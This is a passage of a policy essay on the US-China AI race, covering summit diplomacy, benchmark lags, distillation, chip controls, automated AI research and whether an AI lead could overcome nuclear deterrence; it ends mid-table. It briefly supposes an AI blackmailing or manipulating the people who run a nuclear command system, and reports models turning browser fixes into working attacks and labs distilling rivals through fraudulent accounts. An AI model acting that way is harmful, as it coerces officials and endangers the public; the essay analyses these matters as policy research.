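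The third meeting took place on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. This would go further than Xi's November 2024 understanding with President Joe Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the new agreement. In its account, China says that AI should remain under human control but does not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has said how much human involvement would be enough, for example whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole.

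Trump announced the next day that he and Xi would also create "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would start, as KJZZ noted in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). At the APEC summit, Trump had opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

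The talks have not ended the competition over chips. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that the Commerce Department issued its rule on overseas data centres in the same week as the summit, and that two Chinese ministries objected. Its report *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes Trump as saying, "Whoever wins SI wins", at the press conference where he announced the guardrails. In the same report, the Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan says the United States seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

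That may be as much as either government will accept for now. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk, according to a Straits Times article on the safety talks. But Chan also said that an AI arms-control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to the newspaper's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

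## How long a lead in AI lasts

In 2026 the best American models were about four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones, according to most tests that measure the gap in time. The range is wide because testers compare different models on different tasks, and because a lag in months is hard to define.

Epoch AI, an American research group, combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard AI tests, into a single score. On this score, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. This was roughly the gap between the United States and China, since the leading open models were Chinese and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored slightly below Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6.

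Epoch counts an open model as level with an older closed one unless the older one is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the average lag grows to six months. The lag also depends on which closed model it is measured from. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, it scored 151.6. That was above GPT-5 (150.0), which was eight months old, and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was five months old, so Kimi K2.6 could reasonably be described as either eight or five months behind.

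The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that spring that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of two months. DeepSeek had picked the benchmarks it reported, while CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that are not public. DeepSeek's model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one mathematics competition, but on a private programming test DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI's overall ratings imply that if DeepSeek's model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93 percent chance.

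Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models can attack computer systems. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had lagged by six to ten months. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's four-month-old Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks, but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on a long simulated attack. AISI would not predict whether open models would soon match the much larger jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

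Moonshot's Kimi K3, released the same month, did not match them. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. A model a few months behind can therefore lack the ability an attacker most wants. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

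Percentage measures make the gap look much smaller. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index says the gap has "effectively closed", with an American lead of 2.7 percent in March. The figure appears to come from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Arena's ratings work like chess ratings and have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between them means little. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic a rating of 1,503 and Alibaba 1,449, which implies that voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58 percent of the time. That margin is small for someone choosing a chatbot, but most voters probably don't ask for anything that only the strongest models can do.

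Bloomberg Intelligence found a similar gap of 3 percent in October, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, where Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on a different index, which had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse. Two models can have similar scores on a test that both mostly pass and very different scores on a harder one. The harder tests matter more to the case for a decisive advantage, which concerns abilities that only the leader has.

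### Models the public cannot test

Nearly all of these figures describe models that companies have released. A country trying to automate AI research would use its newest internal model, and the gap between internal models could be larger or smaller.

Epoch thinks its figure may be too low because leading closed labs sometimes don't release their most capable models. As a hypothetical example, if an American company tested each model for four months before releasing it and a Chinese company for one, a six-month gap between releases would mean a nine-month gap between working models. A secret Chinese government project would make the true gap smaller than the public figures, but it would need many of the chips that Chinese companies already say they lack.

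Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's estimate of four months would give CAISI's eight. But according to the analysis, private tests can exaggerate the gap if testers use outside hosting companies that run the Chinese models badly.

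### How a lead leaks

Publication is the oldest way that AI ideas spread between countries. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's frontier models, in a 2017 paper that anyone could read. American companies have since become more secretive. DeepSeek and other Chinese labs still publish detailed reports, so published ideas now flow into the United States as well as out of it.

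Open release gives away a finished model, and AISI points out that this cannot be undone. Once people have downloaded copies, the developer can no longer monitor them, restore their safeguards or withdraw them. The leading American labs keep their best models closed, so open release currently helps everyone else catch up with both countries more than it helps China catch up with the United States. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. A country that leads in cyberweapons therefore has to worry about small states and criminals as well as its main rival.

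A company can also help its rivals just by showing that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which did much better at mathematics and programming because OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept the model and method secret, but DeepSeek released R1 four months later. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model, though it had not fully caught up. By comparison, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4.

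A demonstration saves followers time by showing them which idea works. If five ideas look equally promising and each takes six months to test, a leader that tries them one at a time needs 18 months on average to find the one that works. A follower that can see which idea succeeded needs six. In February 2024, however, DeepSeek had already published the training algorithm it later used for R1, and a follower without that experience would probably have taken longer.

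Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, comes closer to copying the model itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges that it attributed to Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.AI and other Chinese developers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Better detection may account for part of the increase.

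These counts come from a competitor of the companies it accuses, and they do not measure how much the Chinese models gained from distillation. Moonshot says that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture. But a person familiar with Z.AI told Reuters that American safeguards against distillation had helped to delay the company's next flagship model, which suggests that Z.AI had been relying on distillation. Distillation can also copy only the abilities that appear in the original model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may explain Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattacks, which would make sense if the American models refused to demonstrate them.

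Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. The founder of Moonshot and Tencent's chief AI scientist both returned to China from the United States. But Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that most of the movement is in the other direction. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. A general brain drain to China is therefore unlikely, but a few people could still pass on an important secret.

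Theft could end a lead much faster. Z.AI's next flagship model has roughly 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Stored at one byte each, they would take up about 3 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. No government has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model, but related technical secrets have been stolen. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres for the benefit of China.

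### Chips, power and secrecy

Anyone who steals a model still needs chips to run it, so chips are the most promising source of a lasting lead. The American rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres targets this dependence on chips. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some data-centre operators already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

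Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the computing power for its training and prefers overseas suppliers. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that capacity inside China could not make up for losing those suppliers, and that the next major model, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. Longer gaps between releases would increase Moonshot's average lag even if each new model were no further behind at release than before. If every new model were four months behind at release, the average lag would be seven months with a release every six months and ten months with a release every year.

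Kyle Chan told VOA that safeguards against distillation would have a quicker effect than limits on computing, because they interfere with post-training, the stage that refines a model for particular tasks. He expects the limits on computing to hurt mainly pretraining, the long first stage that gives a flagship model its basic abilities. But they may also hurt post-training, which uses a growing share of computing power. Qian cites a projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share at OpenAI and Anthropic will reach 55 percent by late 2026, up from about 5 percent in early 2024.

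China's own chips are a partial substitute for Nvidia's. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second and Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 50 quadrillion, so it would take about 25 of the Huawei chips to match the speed of one Nvidia chip. The gap in memory is smaller, with the Huawei chip having half as much as Nvidia's. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 will be critical for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

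More chips have not always produced a proportionate lead. Epoch's rough estimates suggest that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one-eleventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Less than six months after GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0. Followers can save computing power by using better algorithms, avoiding the leader's failed experiments and distilling its models. Chips could become more valuable once AI does most of the research, because they would also determine how many AI researchers a country could run. But if research speed grows with roughly the square root of computing power, as Parrack's estimate implies, a ninefold advantage would make research only about three times as fast.

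Electricity favours China, which generates about twice as much as the United States, but for now it is a weaker source of advantage than chips. Qian argues that cheap power helps China run less efficient chips but cannot make up for its lack of advanced ones. If China obtained enough advanced chips, its electricity supply could become a serious advantage, so the American lead in hardware may be less secure over ten years than over two.

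A leader could stop many of the leaks by keeping its best model secret. Rivals could not distil a model they cannot query, and they would learn less about which ideas had worked. But the company would lose the income from selling the model, which American labs need to pay for their data centres. The US government could replace that income, but this would be close to the national project it has so far declined to run. Secrecy would also do little to stop departing staff, or spies already inside the company, from passing on what they know.

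### Lithography and stealth

Some technological leads have lasted for decades. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of chip-printing machines that use extreme ultraviolet lithography. Each machine produces light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres by firing a laser at tiny drops of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Almost everything absorbs this light, including air and glass, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and focus the light with mirrors accurate to a fraction of a nanometre. ASML and its suppliers spent about two decades making the machines reliable enough for factories.

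A rival with complete drawings of ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines would still have to learn how to make the parts and keep them working together. The Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell these machines to China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip.

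Stealth aircraft are an even better example of the difference between knowing an idea and being able to use it. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published equations in 1962 for how radar waves scatter from the edges of objects. The US Air Force had his work translated, and Lockheed's engineers used it to design the F-117, which entered service in 1983. China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, 34 years after the F-117. Besides the equations, builders of stealth aircraft needed special materials, very precise manufacturing and a great deal of testing.

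The 34 years reflect more than the difficulty of developing stealth. The Soviet Union put much of its effort into air defences and then collapsed, and China was far poorer for most of the period. A rich rival that made stealth its highest priority might have needed much less time.

AI algorithms spread much as Ufimtsev's equations did, but the machines that make AI chips are among the hardest things in the world to copy. The most durable part of the American lead is therefore in hardware. The machines come from the Netherlands and most of the advanced chips from Taiwan, so that lead depends on allies and on an island that China claims as its own.

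### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Recursive self-improvement could make even a lead in algorithms last, if the leader found new ones faster than they leaked. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. However, people still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role.

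AI can do a large share of the work without speeding it up much. If AI did 26 percent of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps people with the work they still lead, so the true figure could be higher. Even so, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Cunningham and colleagues similarly judged in 2026 that the feedback loops from AI to AI research were "not currently strong enough" to set off a runaway acceleration.

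If self-improvement is helping the leader more than the follower, the gap between countries should widen. Epoch's average lag between open and closed models grew from three months in its October 2025 study to four in early 2026, but AISI's figures for the lag on cyber tasks shrank. Tom's Hardware expects the gap to reach as much as nine months. It does not explain how it arrived at that number, but it attributes the increase to tighter chip controls and safeguards against distillation. A wider gap in 2027 would therefore not be enough to show that self-improvement was extending the American lead.

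The measured lead is much too small to give a decisive advantage unless progress accelerates enormously. The table uses the low end of Aschenbrenner's standard, a 20-year gap in technology, and assumes that the follower copies nothing. The last column shows the largest share of the original work that could still go at its old pace if AI did everything else instantly.

| Lead when research is automated | Speed-up needed | Work that could stay at the old pace |
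|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 60× | 1.7% |
| 8 months | 30× | 3.3% |
| 12 months | 20× | 5% |
| 24 months | 10× | 10% |

With an eight-month lead, AI would have to take over nearly 97 percent of the work, which includes waiting for experiments to finish. Better researchers cannot always shorten that wait. At twice the ordinary pace of progress, the same lead would amount to 16 months of technology. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to secure would lower the required speed-up to between 10 and 20 times, still far above any yet measured. If the follower could copy half of the leader's progress as it happened, the required speed-up would double.

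## Whether an AI lead could overcome a nuclear-armed rival

Nuclear powers protect their second-strike capability by spreading their weapons among submarines, trucks, bombers and deep shelters. An attacker that misses even a few of them may lose several of its own cities. A country that wanted a decisive advantage over China or Russia would therefore have to destroy almost all of the rival's weapons before launch, stop them in flight, prevent the order to fire, or dominate the rival in some way that made its weapons irrelevant.

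In his chapter of the Perry World House collection, Stanford political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed politics mainly because a country can use them against an enemy's population without first defeating its army. Before nuclear weapons, a country as weak as North Korea would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Its government has kept them despite American superiority in almost every other respect.

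Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, in which size and strength count most. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. Better drones and faster planning would make a country stronger in a conventional war, but its cities would be just as vulnerable to nuclear attack.

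### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Rendall and colleagues cite Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks's group and others for the claim that AI might find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile launchers. It could find submarines by combining faint signals from many sensors. A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes long-standing efforts to use AI to pick such disturbances out of the background noise. Superconductors make very sensitive magnetic detectors but need extreme cold. If AI discovered some that worked at higher temperatures, large detection networks would be easier to build, though nobody has confirmed such a discovery.

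The attacker would have to succeed against nearly every weapon at about the same time. Suppose, with invented figures, that it has a 95 percent chance of sinking each of six submarines and a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers. If the outcomes are independent, it has a 74 percent chance of sinking all the submarines and a 37 percent chance of destroying all the launchers. Its chance of doing both is 27 percent, and one surviving submarine could carry a dozen or more nuclear missiles.

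Fearon expects the defender to make those odds worse, for example with decoys. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them. He also draws on Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, which argues that combining so much sensor data into one reliable picture may be impossible for any computer. The attacker also could not rehearse against the real target. A superintelligence would have to estimate the attack's chances from simulations, and leaders relying on that estimate would have no good way to check it.

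The American war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, provides some evidence about mobile launchers. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days (Steckler, 2026, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*). Yet in early May, US intelligence judged that Iran still had about 70 percent of its mobile launchers and had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz (The Irish Times, 2026, *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*). The White House insisted that Iran's military had been crushed. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* puts Iran's remaining missiles at up to 2,500 and reports that American officials find the exact number hard to track.

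A nuclear first strike would be easier than that campaign in one way and harder in two. A nuclear warhead can destroy a launcher even if the attacker knows only roughly where it is. But the attacker would have minutes rather than weeks, and missing 30 percent of the launchers, or even 3 percent, could be disastrous.

Fearon's argument is strongest if the rival has time to adapt. He accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against current nuclear forces, and that politics and organisation would determine how quickly a country could adapt. The best opportunity for a disarming strike would therefore come from a sudden advance that the rival did not notice, or noticed too late to build decoys and move its submarines. Even then, the attacker would be relying on a system it had never tried, and could lose its own cities if that system failed.

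### Stopping the missiles in flight

Some advocates think superintelligence could build a missile defence that lets almost nothing through, but that is a very demanding standard against nuclear weapons. Suppose a rival fires 300 warheads and the defence has a 99 percent chance of stopping each one. On average, three warheads would get through, and if the results are independent, the chance of stopping all 300 is about 5 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of stopping them all, the defence would need about a 99.98 percent chance of stopping each one, or about one miss in 5,800 attempts.

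| Warheads fired | Chance of stopping each | Average number that get through | Chance of stopping all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 90% | 30 | Almost none |
| 300 | 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 300 | 99.983% | 0.05 | 95% |
| 600 | 99% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 600 | 99.983% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1,500 | 99.983% | 0.26 | 77% |

The requirement is easier to meet if the defender can shoot at each warhead twice. Two independent shots, each with a 99 percent chance of success, stop a warhead 99.99 percent of the time, which gives a 97 percent chance of stopping all 300. But real failures often have a common cause, such as a software error or a blinded radar. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a fault that reduces every interceptor's success rate to 50 percent. If the fault occurs, each warhead has a 25 percent chance of surviving both shots, so about 75 get through. Nobody could test the system against a full-scale attack,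 and it would look nearly perfect until it failed.

Decoys create a different problem by using up interceptors. If each of the 300 warheads travels with nine decoys that the defence cannot distinguish from it, the defence faces 3,000 objects. With 1,000 interceptors, it can fire at only a third of them. Even if 99 percent of its shots hit, it will stop about 99 real warheads and miss about 201. AI could help the defence tell warheads from decoys, but the attacker could also use AI to design more convincing decoys.

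Fearon adds that an attacker could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid missiles entirely. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, partly because it worries about American missile defences. A country could also get around a missile shield by smuggling weapons across a border. Fearon's example is Ukraine's 2025 raid, which used drones hidden deep inside Russia to attack several airfields. But some of the aircraft that Ukraine hit could carry nuclear weapons, so the raid also showed that a cheap surprise attack can damage part of a nuclear arsenal.

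A defence that cut the number of cities destroyed from hundreds to three might make the country leading in AI bolder in a crisis and its threats more believable. But few governments would accept losing three cities to win a dispute, so the advantage would remain partial unless that country was unusually reckless or thought its survival was at stake.

### Disrupting the command system

A country that could stop launch orders from reaching its rival's weapons would not need to find every launcher first. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is a powerful tool for breaching computer defences and could threaten nuclear command systems.

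Fearon's main reply is that countries already keep much of this equipment disconnected from outside networks and could isolate it more strictly. Submarines and some mobile launchers would still need radio signals, but governments could protect these with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. They could also program missiles in advance to need no contact after launch. He admits that this would be dangerous because a mistaken launch would be harder to stop.

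Disruption of the rival's command system would also be temporary. Unless the attacker destroyed the weapons or overthrew the government while the system was down, the rival could repair it and retaliate. A cyberattack might give the attacker more time for a first strike, but the attacker would still have to find the submarines and launchers.

An attacker could instead use AI to blackmail or manipulate the people who run the command system. Fearon offers no countermeasure against an AI that could do this reliably, but he thinks a country facing one would have worse problems than the threat to its nuclear command system.

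### From invention to a working force

Even a reliable way to find submarines would have little military value until a country had built and deployed the equipment and trained people to use it. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040, the science would have reached the level otherwise expected in about 2130. The US Navy plans to build 12 Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one first deployed, sensing would be 50 years ahead of the level otherwise expected when that submarine retired.

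The example is a warning to countries that rely on submarines, because a rival might learn how to find new submarines while they were still under construction. But the rival would also have to turn its scientific lead into equipment. If each sensor could detect a submarine 10 kilometres away, a hypothetical range, covering the world's oceans would take more than a million sensors. The other country might notice the sensors where its submarines patrol, and remove them or send the submarines elsewhere.

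Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, told the OpenAI team that the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. He compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone sitting in front of a feast with their jaw wired shut. An article in The Cipher Brief claims that armed forces take years rather than months to absorb AI. It offers little direct evidence for this, and some of the people it quotes work for security companies.

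Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, gives better evidence, noting that the US Army spent 12 years replacing its fitness test, a much simpler change than learning a new way to fight. The manager of an Army AI programme said in 2024 that the service's data was scattered and unlabelled, which made it poorly suited to training AI. The Pentagon has also struggled to buy simple machines in quantity. Its Replicator programme, which began in 2023, was supposed to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly but produced only hundreds (Scharre, *Losing the War of the Future*, Foreign Affairs, 2026).

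The American military can move faster when its leaders insist. After Defense Secretary Robert Gates made armoured vehicles a priority in 2007, the military fielded 10,000 of them in about 18 months. Steckler expects a total war against a country like China to remove most, but not all, of the obstacles to military AI. The United States has no ready substitutes for some Chinese drone parts and might not have time to develop them once fighting began.

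Software spreads faster than hardware, but its benefits can depend on the hardware. An American intelligence official said the number of targets the Maven system could process rose from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000 with image recognition, and to 5,000 after Anthropic's Claude was added. But American forces struck only about 340 targets a day in the first 38 days of the Iran war. Aircraft, munitions or the choice of worthwhile targets must therefore have limited the campaign more than the speed of target processing.

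Slow absorption affects the balance between two countries only if one is slower than the other. Suppose a new model appears in the United States eight months before China has an equivalent, and each military takes three years to put it to use. The United States still gets the new capability eight months earlier. If China needs only two years, it gets the capability four months before the United States. Differences in absorption speed can therefore erase a lead in AI, or increase it if the leader also adopts faster.

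Advocates can answer that advanced AI would speed up absorption by designing factories and training programmes. Fearon agrees that the most important military effect of AI could be a much more efficient defence industry. But he argues that someone would still have to make thousands of decisions about production and training, and settle disputes among people with different aims. This is a good reason to expect delays wherever people still make those decisions, but a government willing to hand them to AI might move much faster.

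### What the wars in Ukraine and Iran show

The wars in Ukraine and Iran show how much damage cheap drones can do to a stronger opponent. Ukraine has used drone boats and anti-ship missiles to sink 13 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. A $300,000 drone boat can cripple a warship that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The Council on Foreign Relations essay *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran* calls this the age of "precise mass", in which small states and even armed groups can field accurate weapons in large numbers.

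Many Ukrainian drones use AI to fly the last few hundred metres to a target if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. A think-tank report that Steckler cites found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. One company sells a guidance module for $300. If a basic drone cost a hypothetical $500 and got through 15 percent of the time, each success would cost about $3,300. With the module and a 75 percent success rate, it would cost about $1,070. This kind of guidance does not require a frontier model, and every drone system in Ukraine still needs at least one human operator.

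Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones between 28 February and 8 April, according to Scharre. It killed seven American service members, damaged or destroyed at least eight aircraft, and kept control of the Strait of Hormuz. The United States and its partners shot down 1,700 Iranian missiles and drones, but a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, while an Iranian Shahed drone costs about $35,000. The United States used about half of its Patriot missiles and at least half of its THAAD interceptors, which are meant for ballistic missiles.

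Cheaper defences could change this. Merops interceptor drones cost about $15,000 each, less than half the price of a $35,000 Shahed. But if a Shahed costs only $7,000, as some estimates suggest, the attacker would still spend less.

Scharre concludes that drones and AI are reducing the American military advantage because they spread too quickly for any country to keep them to itself. In his view, using a technology well matters more than having it first. He cites Stephen Biddle's finding that opponents in land wars between 1956 and 1992 were on average less than three years apart in military technology, so most of these wars were not decided by one side having weapons from a later era.

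The evidence from Iran seriously weakens the idea that better AI lets a country impose its will. The United States had much better AI, control of the skies and an opponent without nuclear weapons, and it still did not achieve its aims. Strikes were continuing in July, when American intelligence analysts described the two countries as stuck between peace and war, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). But the war tested only the AI of early 2026, mostly as an aid to human planners, so it is weak evidence about what superintelligence could do. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also cautions that neither AI warfare nor Iran's strategy of wearing down a stronger enemy was new.

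Charles Ferguson, a technology investor and policy analyst, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from these wars in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026). He calls the belief that drone warfare favours small countries "flatly wrong" and thinks AI is shifting military power towards countries that can combine huge drone fleets with large data centres. In his view, the United States failed in Iran because its forces were obsolete, and with tens of thousands of coordinated drones a day it could have found many more of Iran's launchers and boats and perhaps kept the Strait of Hormuz open.

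Ferguson says military power will depend on drone factories, AI infrastructure, training data and the ability to overcome resistance from established interests. China is strong in manufacturing but has little combat data because it last fought a war in 1979. The United States has better data and AI but no competitive drone industry. Ukraine makes 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day (3.7 to 7.3 million a year) according to Ferguson, or four million a year according to Scharre. The US Army is buying only 50,000.

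Ferguson is right that Iran's success against the forces the United States had does not show how it would fare against the forces the United States could build. But his alternative is hypothetical and assumes that Iran would not have adapted. He also discloses investments in Nvidia, Microsoft and many AI companies, which might benefit from the military spending he recommends. More importantly for a contest with China or Russia, he sets nuclear weapons aside in his list of what determines power. If he is correct, AI could help a great power defeat smaller countries more easily, but that power would still need another way to overcome a nuclear deterrent.

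An AI lead could also matter in limited fighting between nuclear powers. Fearon thinks it might help a country take or hold territory that the other side did not consider vital. It could also help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He expects AI to favour defenders overall, because attackers must expose themselves to cross open ground. Such gains could be very important to people in the disputed territory, but they would be only a partial advantage.

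### Ways around deterrence

A country might become dominant without giving its rival a reason to use nuclear weapons. If AI made the American economy many times larger than China's, China could hardly threaten credibly to destroy American cities over economic growth alone. Nuclear weapons protect a government from invasion much better than from economic decline or political collapse. The Soviet Union, for example, broke apart in 1991 despite having tens of thousands of them.

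But the United States did not gain control of Russia when the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia kept its nuclear weapons and was later able to invade Ukraine despite having a much smaller economy than the Western countries that opposed it. Economic dominance might greatly reduce a rival's influence but leave it able to refuse direct orders. If the leading country used its wealth to threaten the rival's survival, for instance with a blockade, the rival's nuclear threats would become believable again. Fearon expects a nuclear power to use such threats to resist any coercion over vital interests.

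Persuasion might work better because the target might not know it was under attack. A country could use AI to change what a rival's voters or leaders wanted, and they would have little reason to retaliate against a policy they had come to support. In a 2026 study cited by Rendall and colleagues, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems could out-persuade expert humans. But persuading individuals is very different from directing a foreign government, which has rival factions and can restrict what its citizens see. Fearon considers mass mind control fanciful and expects AI propaganda mainly to make people more divided and less trusting. That could badly weaken a rival without making it obedient.

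### Whether people can judge a superintelligence's options

All of these arguments depend on human ideas about what a superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Gorillas could expect a stronger animal, but they would never think of a rifle. Similarly, a list of countermeasures to every known form of attack may not cover the attack a superintelligence would use.

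Fearon replies that people can't usefully discuss policy if they may imagine AI doing anything that physics allows, so he looks for limits. No opponent, however intelligent, can predict which of two plans a general will choose by tossing a coin in private. A superintelligence would also lack much of the information it needed to forecast a war, and its weapons would still have to be made in factories. These limits make some kinds of perfect attack unlikely, but Fearon admits that they are loose.

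Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, just as viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine. This is a good reason not to treat Fearon's conclusion as certain. But it does not address Gwern's objection to racing without a plan for using the lead. Fearon adds that nobody could safely trust even their own government with such godlike powers.

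## What past technological leads gave the countries that held them

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. This is the closest any modern great power has come to the decisive advantage that advocates of an AI race want. The United States developed the weapons in a race against Germany, which had already stopped trying to build a bomb.

### The race with Germany

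The United States and Britain built the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first. But Germany had decided in 1942 not to make a serious attempt, as Holloway explains in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. In November 1944, before the Allied bomb was ready, American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing how little German physicists had achieved. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project because the Allies were no longer racing Germany, but almost everyone else stayed.

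*‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* argues that the Manhattan Project's leaders should have asked at that point what they would do with a monopoly, since using the bomb was bound to make other countries want one. The Soviet effort was small until Stalin ordered a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima.

Starting the Manhattan Project was reasonable given what the Allies knew in 1941, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission and Germany had excellent physicists. The Soviet Union might have built a bomb eventually even without the American example. But the project continued at full speed after the threat of a German bomb, its original justification, had gone. A government that rushed to build superintelligence because it feared China was building it might find it just as hard to stop if it learned that China was not.

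### What the monopoly achieved

The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs, but for most of that period it had very few. The table's figures up to 1949 come from *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter on the monopoly, and the later ones come from US Department of Energy (DOE) stockpile records.

| Year | American nuclear weapons | Events |
|---|---|---|
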